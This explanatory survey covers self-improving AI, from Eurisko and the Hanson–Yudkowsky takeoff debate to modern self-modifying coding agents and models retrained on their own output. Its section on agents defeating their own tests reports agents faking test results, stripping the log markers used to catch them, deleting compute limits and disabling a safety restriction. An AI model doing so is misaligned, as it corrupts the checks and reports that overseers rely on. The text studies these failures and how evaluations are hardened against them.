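A program could design better fleets without getting better at learning. To test for self-improvement, the researchers could repeatedly change the rules of the game and count the battles each program needed to reach a set standard each time. Each program would keep the heuristics it had written, while a copy of it would lose them after every round. If the number of battles kept falling only for the programs that kept their heuristics, earlier learning would be making later learning easier.

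The budget has to limit operations as well as battles. A language model that won after 10,000 battles would show that Eurisko did not simply need more trials, but it would have used far more computation than Lenat had. Researchers could also train a small neural network from scratch on records of earlier battles, using no more than 2.6 × 10¹³ microinstructions. If each arithmetic operation took 100 microinstructions, that would be enough to train a network of 10,000 adjustable weights on about 4 million examples. If this network proposed better fleets than Eurisko's heuristics did, a better design was already feasible in 1981. If only much larger networks did so, that design would have required faster computers.

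## Eurisko and Cyc in arguments about an intelligence explosion

Nobody has run that experiment, so people who forecast AI have had to argue from the published record. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of self-improving AI, have drawn opposite lessons from Eurisko and Cyc since 1998. They disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a single system to get through it in weeks or hours. Hanson expected AI to greatly speed up economic growth, but he thought many systems and their owners would improve together.

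### A few large insights or many small ones

The argument began on a mailing list for futurists, where Yudkowsky had named Eurisko as one of the few "big wins" in AI. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that if half a dozen insights explained most of the field's progress, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But programmers need years of reading and experience, so Hanson concluded that progress depends on many small insights. He added that Lenat had learned the same thing from Eurisko.

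Yudkowsky replied the same day by summarizing five AI systems in about a sentence each. Eurisko's insight, in his summary, was that heuristics that apply to any field can also be used to improve heuristics. He wrote that a short statement, such as the central idea of general relativity, can still take years to understand. He thought Lenat was wrong to turn to small pieces of knowledge, and pointed out that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

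Yudkowsky's sentence about Eurisko is nearly the assumption Lenat made in 1976. Lenat then spent years on failed attempts and had to redesign the program's slots before heuristics could improve one another at all. Eurisko's history supports Hanson on how much detailed work an insight requires.

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the subject again in a series of blog posts in 2008, which they and colleagues later collected in a book. Hanson found it plausible, as Lenat argued, that architecture (a program's general design) is overrated and that AI learns slowly mainly because it knows so little. If so, a clever redesign would not let one program race ahead of the rest, because it would still have to acquire knowledge that is spread across the whole economy. Hanson also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, since no other collection matched its size and integration.

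He backed this up with a 1993 statement by Lenat and his colleague Guha, who called content the bottleneck and dismissed architecture, implementation and representation as "empty AIR". But the clearest improvement in Eurisko's work on heuristics came from changing the representation by breaking the code into smaller slots, which added no facts about the world.

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. It could change even the rules that changed its rules, whereas people can invent better methods but can't rewrite their own brains. By his account, Eurisko stopped improving because its changes led to too few further changes. He said it lacked "insight", meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus does.

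When Hanson asked why Lenat's theory was wrong, Yudkowsky replied with only the titles of five of his essays. He also proposed testing programs like Cyc by replacing the English names in them with meaningless symbols and seeing what they could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play the same. He thought Cyc might still count and check simple logic. This is an objection to typing in knowledge as sentences, and it doesn't show that Eurisko had enough knowledge. "Insight" is a kind of knowledge, so his diagnosis of Eurisko is closer to Lenat's than it seemed in their argument.

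### The multiplication factor

In 1998, Yudkowsky had already described a threshold at which an increase in intelligence makes a system efficient enough to sustain a chain reaction of further increases. He called it the "Transcend Point", in a passage that Hanson quoted in reply. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the idea with the Chicago reactor of 1942, a pile of uranium and graphite. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, but someone without his theory might have expected one more layer to make little difference.

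Let *r* be Yudkowsky's multiplication factor, the average number of further improvements that each one leads to. If *r* is below 1, the total from one initial improvement is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.9 the total is 10, with 0.99 it is 100, and with 0.9994 it is about 1,700. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky gave an example in which the sum stays small. An optimizing compiler that never has time to try every possible speed-up makes itself 20 per cent faster, so it can search 20 per cent further the next time. If gains are proportional to search, its total gain rises to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and approaches 25, the limit the formula gives for *r* = 0.2. He thought Eurisko did better, but that its *r* was also below 1.

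He expected a sharp change because he thought returns would seldom fall close to the threshold. Evolution, though it works blindly, had improved brains to the human level with no visible slowdown. Human brains then hardly changed, yet they produced knowledge at an accelerating rate. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would add a feedback loop that neither process had, so he expected its progress to either stop or explode. A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would require an exact and unlikely pattern of diminishing returns.

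This argument relies heavily on human evolution, which is a single case. Also, only a lineage that produced intelligence can look back on its own history, so the record may make the path look easier than it was. Hanson had objected in 1998 that the sharp changes in human history were changes in growth rates. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

### Rising difficulty and slow rounds

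Self-improvement differs from a nuclear chain reaction because improvements get harder to find, while a neutron released late is as effective as an earlier one. Hanson argued that an AI would sensibly start with the easiest ideas and those most likely to work. Yudkowsky had replied that the important process was the series of AIs that programmers would build, and that each would either reach its full potential within hours or bog down. Hanson thought the same problem would arise there, because programmers also try their best ideas for a new architecture first.

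If *r* starts at 1.5 and falls by 10% each round, the number of improvements grows for four rounds and then shrinks. The total is about 20, even though the process began well above the threshold. A major insight could raise *r* by making many later problems easier. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so a self-improving AI would not grow as smoothly as a reactor. He still thought it made sense to ask what its average factor was.

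Speed depends on the length of each round as well as the factor. At 1.0006, the value in Fermi's pile, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. The pile completed them in two minutes, but if each round of AI improvement took a month, doubling would take 96 years. A fast takeoff needs a factor well above 1, very short rounds, or both. Rounds cannot be shorter than the work that AI cannot speed up. If experiments or chip manufacturing of this kind take a tenth of each round, even infinitely fast thinking would make the rounds only ten times shorter.

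In 2008 Yudkowsky had come close to saying that history ruled out a gradual takeoff, but by 2013 he was treating the shape of these returns as an open problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines how much more ability a mind gains by reinvesting the ability it has. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of brains and the efficiency of human civilization, and considered the bias from observing only a species that succeeded. He treated the minimum conditions for an explosion and whether it would be local or widespread as separate questions. He still expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware, though he did not rule out a large agency starting with enormous computing power.

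### Whether running Eurisko was a risk

A program might be dangerous even if it has only a small chance of setting off a takeoff. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* illustrates this with a toll bridge. A cautious revenue estimate assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design allows for ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that takeoff requires nearly human intelligence, while a cautious designer assumes that a self-modifying program could start one without general intelligence.

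By the second standard, Lenat should have considered the possibility of a takeoff before he first ran Eurisko. One participant in an online discussion started by wodow remembers Yudkowsky saying so, and others report that he put the risk at 5 per cent. Critics call this far too high because Eurisko came nowhere near a takeoff, and neither did Cyc, which had far more computing power. They add that Lenat could have seen at the time that his computer was slow and that Eurisko could change itself only in limited ways. Defenders reply that this is hindsight. They compare Lenat to someone who understands chain reactions but does not know how much uranium an explosion takes, and who therefore has good reason to worry about a small lump.

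Eurisko's failure to take off is only weak evidence about how risky it was to run. Suppose someone thinks a 5 per cent risk and practically no risk are equally likely. A takeoff is improbable in either case, so when none happens, the probability that the risk was 5 per cent falls only from 50 per cent to 48.7. The way Eurisko failed is better evidence. It filled its agenda with copies of a rule and broke its own code, and Lenat had to repair the damage. These failures make a very low risk more plausible, but Lenat could learn of them only by running the program.

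The dispute returned when *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) called for an open-source version. It said that nobody had reproduced Lenat's results, and asked whether Eurisko might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unconscious cues. Yudkowsky objected to the project and was glad that Lenat had not published the code. He worried that people would keep making such programs slightly more capable without knowing how many steps away disaster was, though he did not claim that Eurisko itself could have destroyed the world. He argued that a safe system would need a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying, and that people would not arrive at one by throwing together whatever worked.

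One commenter replied that AI was not making even incremental progress, citing a leading group's 2005 paper about a simulated monkey in a five-by-five-square playroom. Another thought that the fear was the real danger, because it might discourage work on software that humanity would need in order to survive. A third suggested a version of Eurisko that worked only on mathematics, produced only proofs and lost its memory after each run. Others answered that people would adapt its methods to less restricted uses.

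The playroom argument has held up poorly because it predicted later progress from the slow progress of 2009. Nobody appears to have reported anything alarming from Eurisko's recovered code, but this is only slightly reassuring because no long run has been published.

### How the predictions turned out

One reader later searched about 700 pages of the debate and related writing for predictions that could by then be checked against events, and judged Hanson slightly ahead.

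| Question | Positions in the debate | Verdict | Objection or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Hanson: yes. Yudkowsky: no | Yudkowsky | Cyc did find paying customers |
| Would AI arrive before computer emulations of human brains? | Hanson leaned towards emulations, Yudkowsky towards AI | Yudkowsky, by a little | Both were very unsure about dates |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson: yes. Yudkowsky: hardly at all | Hanson | Developers mostly retrain models, and merging two networks usually requires a shared starting point |
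| Would a better method for one AI help others? | Hanson: yes. Yudkowsky: mostly no | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant only changes that an AI makes to itself |
| Would progress depend on huge amounts of computing power? | Hanson: largely. Yudkowsky: no | Hanson | Today's algorithms might have achieved a lot on the computers of 2008 |

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take far more computing power. Some trained language models can run on a laptop, but the most capable ones need much more computing power, and training them takes an enormous amount.

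The reviewer awarded no point on the value of existing human knowledge. The Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. But language models, which can do far more kinds of work, learn from much of what people have written.

It was just as hard to judge who was right about the number of insights needed. A single design, the transformer, turned out to work for text, images and speech, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but developers have also improved it through hundreds of small refinements, which fits Hanson's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still held that intelligence comes from having many tools, most of them fairly specific. Yudkowsky maintains that later developments have supported his view more than Hanson's.

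Readers of the scoring did not always agree on what each man had predicted, so a narrow lead means little. The predictions were also side issues, and none tested whether self-improvement can pass the threshold. They do bear on the lesson Hanson took from Lenat, which was half right because AI did need an enormous amount of human knowledge but got almost none of it from Cyc.

The argument has since moved away from Eurisko and Cyc. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to the Scopes trial's, but argues that Hanson's version of gradualism is less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the leading gradualist after his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revised some of Hanson's arguments and added others.

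### How much Eurisko can show about takeoff

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's theories both imply that a program like Eurisko would stall, so the fact that it did gives little reason to prefer either theory. Yudkowsky wrote that an early AI left to improve itself would stop almost at once, and that programmers would have to push it along until its improvements were large enough to lead to others. Hanson expected no isolated program to get far.

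Lenat's help also makes it impossible to work out Eurisko's factor from its published results. Suppose a person contributes *s* useful changes in every round, and each change leads on average to *r* others in the next. If *r* is below 1, the number of changes per round levels off at *s*/(1 − *r*). A program with *r* = 0.9 and one change a round from its programmer settles at ten changes a round, as does a program with *r* = 0.5 and five changes a round from its programmer. Someone who saw only the steady output could not tell them apart, and might wrongly think either could keep going alone. Fermi's pile behaved the same way below the threshold. Each time the control rod came out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off.

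Self-improvement can also stop through bad luck. Suppose each improvement leads to a random number of further improvements, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1. A chain that starts from one improvement will still die out about 82 per cent of the time. With ten independent starts, all the chains will die out about 14 per cent of the time. Eurisko worked in several fields and made many useful changes, so bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But those attempts weren't independent, because they shared the same code, slow computers and human editor.

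Eurisko is a counterexample to arguments that treat self-modification as sufficient for a takeoff, because it could rewrite its own rules, including the rules for writing rules, and still stalled. It cannot show that a more capable program would also stall, or how fast one would improve if it did not.

Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc uses Eurisko more modestly, to explain why Lenat turned to collecting common sense by hand. The record supports that explanation, whether or not Lenat was right about why Eurisko stalled.

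Better evidence about takeoff would come from several versions of one system, each more capable than the last and each running without help. If researchers logged which changes led to which others, they could estimate *r* for each version. A steady rise in *r* towards 1 would support Yudkowsky's threshold, and an *r* that stayed low as ability grew would count against it.

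## Agents that rewrite their own code around a language model

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that keep this kind of log. Each combines a language model with a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. The model edits the scaffold or some other program, tests score the result, and an archive keeps the variants for further edits. Nobody has to delete bad results each morning, as Lenat did with Eurisko. Researchers have also measured how these programs perform with particular parts removed, which nobody did for AM.

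### How the loop works

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces proofs with tests. It starts from one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a round that goes as follows:

1. The loop picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's failed attempts at programming tasks and proposes one general improvement.
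3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try another 140.
5. The loop archives every agent that still works, even one that scores lower than its parent.

The loop is more likely to select parents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a selection weight of 0.1, while one that solves 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to become the next parent. A ruined copy wastes only one trial, whereas Eurisko damaged the environment it was running in.

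AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The user also supplies instructions and a first program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's uses in data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiled code.

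### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining on text and code supplies much of what Lenat thought Eurisko lacked, a good representation and enough knowledge. Unlike Eurisko, a language model does not need code in short, labelled pieces, because it has learned how programmers use ordinary code. About 51 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could still edit code, a far better record than Eurisko had with its control loop.

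Earlier self-improving systems had to search vast spaces of low-level code or network weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that language models shrink this search drastically because they can propose changes in natural language. The models can also draw on methods that people have already developed. When GPT-4 was given the task of improving a program that improves other programs, it suggested established techniques such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing.

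Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer in 2023, before most coding agents existed. Its first "improver" was a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of a piece of code and kept the highest-scoring one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a puzzle about finding a hidden rule for strings of bits from examples that included some wrong answers.

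The average score on new instances of the puzzle rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The loop and the tests were the same, so the difference came from the model. This fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that a program needs to know a lot before learning becomes useful, although the models differed in reasoning ability as well as knowledge.

An improver that GPT-4 had developed on this puzzle also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes, so some general search methods had evidently carried over. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

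### Scores and costs

Most later systems use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, or Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the best agent so far always makes the next edit. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started it with more tools than the Darwin Gödel Machine had and a second model that checked for loops and other unproductive behaviour. During the run, the agent gave itself better tools for editing files and for finding where a name was defined.

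The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) selects parent agents by how well their descendants perform. At each step, it also selects whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further.

| System | SWE-bench Verified tasks | First agent | Best agent | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50 | 17% | 53% | 15 rounds, about $7,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Up to 200 | 20% | 50% | 80 rounds, two weeks, about $22,000 |
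| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 60 | 40% | 56.7% | 800 task attempts |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8,000 task attempts |

These rows cannot be used to rank the methods, because the language models, starting agents and tasks differed. The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had built around the same model, counting only agents whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced. That agent solved 51 per cent of the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

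Wang and colleagues compared all three methods, starting from the same initial agent and using the same models. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 30 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent's, whose run broke down before using its full budget. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, they used 347 and 2,385 processor-hours, respectively.

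*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has the highest scores among the 2026 successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports them as 78.3 per cent on the 60 tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. Mendel Gödel Machine used a newer language model, so we cannot tell from its scores alone how much the loop contributed.

In program search, open systems have caught up with AlphaEvolve on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a research agent of the same name set 120 records in a few days of running, 97 of them for packing shapes into containers. Some improvements were very small, such as fitting 34 pentagons into a triangle 0.0445 per cent narrower than before. Others were large, including one that reduced the width of the interval for a constant in the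 n-queens chess problem by a factor of 84.

### How much the improved agents contributed

A loop can find better agents even if its ability to find them doesn't improve. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by having the initial agent make all the edits. They also tried keeping only the latest working agent, and always choosing the highest-scoring agent to modify next.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
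|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The first agent's edits produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The rest appears to have depended on agents that had already improved. If the initial gains of 19 and 14 points grew to 30 and 24, Yudkowsky's multiplication factor *r* is 1 − 19/30, or about 0.37, on SWE-bench Verified and 1 − 14/24, or about 0.42, on Polyglot. These estimates are crude, because percentage points do not measure ability evenly. The full version also cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench Verified as the version with a fixed editor. Still, the estimates suggest that improvements led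 to further improvements, but with a factor well below the 1 needed for a chain reaction.

The archive of earlier versions mattered even more. An agent that kept only its latest version made almost no progress, because one poor edit made every later edit harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a program that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

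### The language model as a fixed base

The fixed part of the Darwin Gödel Machine is much larger than Eurisko's protected core. It includes the language model, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parent agents, and the procedure that turns failures into instructions.

*Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for writing instructions suits only coding benchmarks, which limits the machine in other fields. The system presented in *Hyperagents* can rewrite the procedure that proposes and applies changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended", but this description is too strong if the ideas for changing the procedure still come from a model that the system cannot improve.

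The model's limits are clearest on tasks where the scaffold can add little. Robeyns and colleagues also ran their agent on competition mathematics and hard science questions. The reasoning model o3-mini alone scored 87 per cent on the mathematics and 79 per cent on the science, while the agent built around it averaged 76 per cent across both. The agent's changes to its scaffold helped little, and the researchers suspected that some had interrupted the model's reasoning.

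Replacing the language model can improve an agent more than a whole run of self-modification. Wang and colleagues tested their first and best agents on problems that had played no part in the best agent's development. With the small model GPT-5 mini, the first agent solved 34.8 per cent and the best agent solved 40.1 per cent, a gain of 5.3 points. Switching the best agent to the larger GPT-5 raised its score by another 8.7 points, to 48.8 per cent.

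Improvements to a scaffold carry over to other models, but unevenly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent for SWE-bench Verified evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent using the same model. With o3-mini, it scored 33 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, an agent that evolved with o3-mini improved the scores of the two Claude models by little more than one percentage point each. Some edits therefore improved the agent in general, while others probably compensated for weaknesses of one model.

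Repeated testing can lead a loop to programs that its fixed language model would not have written in one attempt, so the model does not strictly limit what the loop can find. These loops also meet Haase's closure condition, because each new agent can edit the next. But AM could apply its fixed set of operators to its own products too, and it ran out of good concepts. A language model is a far better operator, though a loop that cannot improve its model may still exhaust the changes the model is likely to suggest.

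### Growing memories and tool libraries

An agent's notes and tool descriptions add computation, as PRODIGY's learned rules did, because the model must process them every time they are in its prompt. They can also distract the model, so the utility problem now affects the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Stateless Language Agents*. They gave a system called CORAL the task of speeding up a program for graphics chips. In CORAL, several agents share discoveries, and each continues one long conversation. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. In 98 per cent of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools. They kept declaring their solutions optimal, and restarting an agent did not help because it resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

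In their own system, the agents keep no conversation history between sessions. Ordinary code stores the programs and test results and gives each agent only what it needs for its next experiment. In speeding up code for a simulated processor, the system matched the best rival's final result using 93 per cent fewer tokens with one model and 84 per cent fewer with another.

The damage from excess context also grew with the length of the run. Removing the isolation between the agents doing the experiments made the resulting program 5 to 11 processor cycles slower after another 100 million tokens. Over a full run of a billion tokens, the difference was 224 cycles, so a short test would have missed most of the effect.

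Keeping too little history also wastes effort, because the model can rewrite code that has already been deleted. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four program-search systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that about 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit had deleted. Épi tries to avoid such repetition by storing lessons and failed approaches outside the prompt and retrieving the ones that seem relevant. This loosely resembles Minton's solution, since the program still has to decide which memories are worth using.

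Scaffold growth is also easier to control if the score includes running cost and time. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, half of the score depends on success, a quarter on money and a quarter on time. A tool that raises success by 10 percentage points doesn't improve the score if it adds $2 or 60 seconds to the average problem. By the end of the main run, the average cost per problem had fallen from $1.91 to $1.70, and the average time from 130 seconds to 115. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored agents only on success, and its better agents cost more to run than the first one. These results suggest that the utility problem has returned but is manageable, at least when the score includes money and time.

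### Whether good agents have good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On the 60 tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the scores the Darwin Gödel Machine uses and 0.44 for those the Self-Improving Coding Agent uses. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27 respectively. Squaring these figures shows that the scores accounted for only 7 to 20 per cent of the variation in how well descendants did.

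The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools an agent's test results with those of all its descendants. If one agent passes six of ten tests and its two offspring pass four each, the family has passed 14 of 30, or 47 per cent. If another agent passes five but its offspring pass six and seven, its family has passed 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. By this measure, the second agent is the better choice of parent, although the first has the higher score. The measure correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 and 0.63, even after the researchers removed the results most closely tied to that score.

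Schmidhuber worked on both this method and the success-story algorithm, which also evaluates a change partly by what follows it. The newer method has the advantage of repeatable tests, and it can return to any earlier agent instead of depending on a single history.

The experiment's design may partly explain why agents' scores were only weakly linked to the quality of their descendants. In the experiment on the 60 tasks, the researchers saved money by using GPT-5 to edit the agents and the weaker GPT-5 mini to take the tests. An agent's score therefore measured how well its scaffold worked with GPT-5 mini, while the quality of its descendants depended on how well the scaffold worked with GPT-5. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a rising benchmark score as proof that a system is getting better at improving itself.

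### Agents that defeated their own tests

Language-model agents have produced false evidence and interfered with checks. In work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote what looked like successful test results without running any tests. The researchers then set the self-improvement loop to reduce this behaviour, using a score from 0 to 2 based on markers that the agent's code added to its logs whenever it actually used a tool.

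One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had ignored an instruction and removed the markers that the checking code needed to detect false results. False results could then continue without affecting the score. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

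Eurisko's self-crediting rule, H59, also raised its score by changing the records the score was based on. But H59 came from edits made without understanding the code, while the modern agent edited its logging code using a model that could read its instructions. Better knowledge of code therefore doesn't remove the problem, and it may make such shortcuts easier to find.

The Self-Taught Optimizer had a related problem. When the researchers put limits on computing time in the improver's own prompt, later versions deleted them, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function. GPT-4 also sometimes wrote code that turned off a safety restriction. Builders of newer systems keep more of the evaluation out of the system's reach. Épi uses an isolated verifier with rules that stay fixed during each investigation, and a system called AIDE² keeps a change to itself only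 after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*.

Even without tampering, a program can also do well on a test without being better at the underlying task. Pelleriti and colleagues used the organizers' private tests to rescore programs written for programming contests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems they tried. On one problem, a system improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

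In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. A system's standards could then improve as it does, which a fixed core like Lenat's does not allow. But evolving evaluators could drift towards approving whatever the agents produce. In its coding experiments, the system limits this danger by getting extra feedback from a reviewer and then running the full Polyglot tests, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls the work preliminary and says longer runs are needed to find its limits.

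### Continued improvement or a plateau

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* makes the optimistic case that its system improves itself more as it gets more computing power. The archive lets later agents build on ideas that were not immediately useful, and rewriting the procedure for making changes could remove another limit. Short experiments can also underestimate a method. The system with no continuing conversations trailed its strongest rival on all four of its large software tasks after 175 million tokens but led on all four after 700 million.

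The detailed records better support the view that these loops level off. Pelleriti and colleagues found a pattern they call "jackpot-then-flat". In a typical run of 100 rounds, the best program appeared about halfway through on contest problems and three-quarters of the way through on mathematical ones. That program was only four to six edits away from the starting one. Most edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

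The Self-Improving Coding Agent may have stopped improving well before its best score. From round 9 on, it scored 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51 per cent, an average of about 45. With only 50 tasks, chance alone can give each score a standard deviation of up to 7 points. The best of seven equally good agents could then be expected to score up to 9 points above their average, enough to explain the 53.

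A score can also stop rising because the test leaves little room for improvement. On a popular problem about packing 26 circles, four search methods reached almost identical results within 5 million tokens, so running them longer could not show which was better. Someone will soon have to supply a different test for a system that solves 93 per cent of Polyglot.

People still do much of this work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals, constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Épi can start its next investigation from a verified result, but people supply the question and set the rules for judging answers. These loops no longer need a person to remove bad edits, but they still depend on people for new problems and on AI developers for better models.

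## Models trained on their own output

Developers can also retrain the language model on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, a judge picks the good ones, and further training makes answers like those more likely. The retrained model then starts the next round. Retraining changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so it could remove the limit that a fixed model sets on an agent's scaffold. Ren and colleagues describe weight changes as slower than scaffold changes but more stable, with gains that carry over to many tasks. Weight changes also take up no room in the prompt, unlike an agent's notes.

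When a model is trained on its own output, the judge of that output matters as much as it did for Eurisko. But retraining can require millions of judgments, far more than Lenat could have made in his morning inspections.

### Three sources of judgement

A model can rate its own answers, for example by the probability it assigns to them. It can also answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Or developers can check the answers with an outside verifier, such as a test suite, a list of known answers or a proof checker.

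A verifier, a majority vote and the model's own ratings can favour different answers. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. Twenty answers are correct, 45 make the same mistake and give the same wrong result, and the other 35 give various other wrong results. A verifier keeps the 20 correct answers. A majority vote rewards the 45 that share a mistake, which makes the mistake more common and the next vote more lopsided. The model's own ratings could favour either group. If 45 answers had been correct and 20 had shared the mistake, the vote would have worked as well as the verifier.

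### Sharpening

A model that learns only from itself can't gain information it did not already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that training on self-ratings can still help through "sharpening", which makes what the model already knows easier to access. Models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one, and training can narrow that gap.

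Part of the gap comes from writing one token at a time. A model might start its answer with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely ways to finish, while after B one ending has probability 0.9. If the model always picks the most likely next token, it produces an answer with probability 0.06, although one answer starting with B has probability 0.36. The model can easily compare the probabilities of these two answers once it has both. Finding the most probable of all possible answers is much harder, and no known method is fast for every prompt.

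The simplest form of sharpening samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-rating, and trains the model to give that answer straight away. Another form uses reinforcement learning, which raises the average rating but penalizes the model for moving far from where it started. If the rating is the logarithm of an answer's original probability, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β),

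where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent move to about 66, 24 and 10. That is an improvement if the first answer is right. If the second is right, the training has done harm.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Training some of the models to give these answers directly also improved their performance.

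The gain from training a model on its own correct answers is limited by which problems it can already sometimes solve. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly a quarter of the time and the other 20 never, so its single-try accuracy is 20 per cent. With 16 samples per problem, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one correct answer to any of the 80. If it can recognize the correct answers, training on them can raise its single-try accuracy towards 80 per cent. Another round would add almost nothing, because the model will still produce no correct answers to the other 20 problems.

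Huang and colleagues prove that this filter-and-retrain method needs coverage, meaning the original model must already give good answers enough probability. Their reinforcement-learning version can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unlikely answers. But it searches for answers that the model itself rates more highly, so it can't correct a model that rates wrong answers highly.

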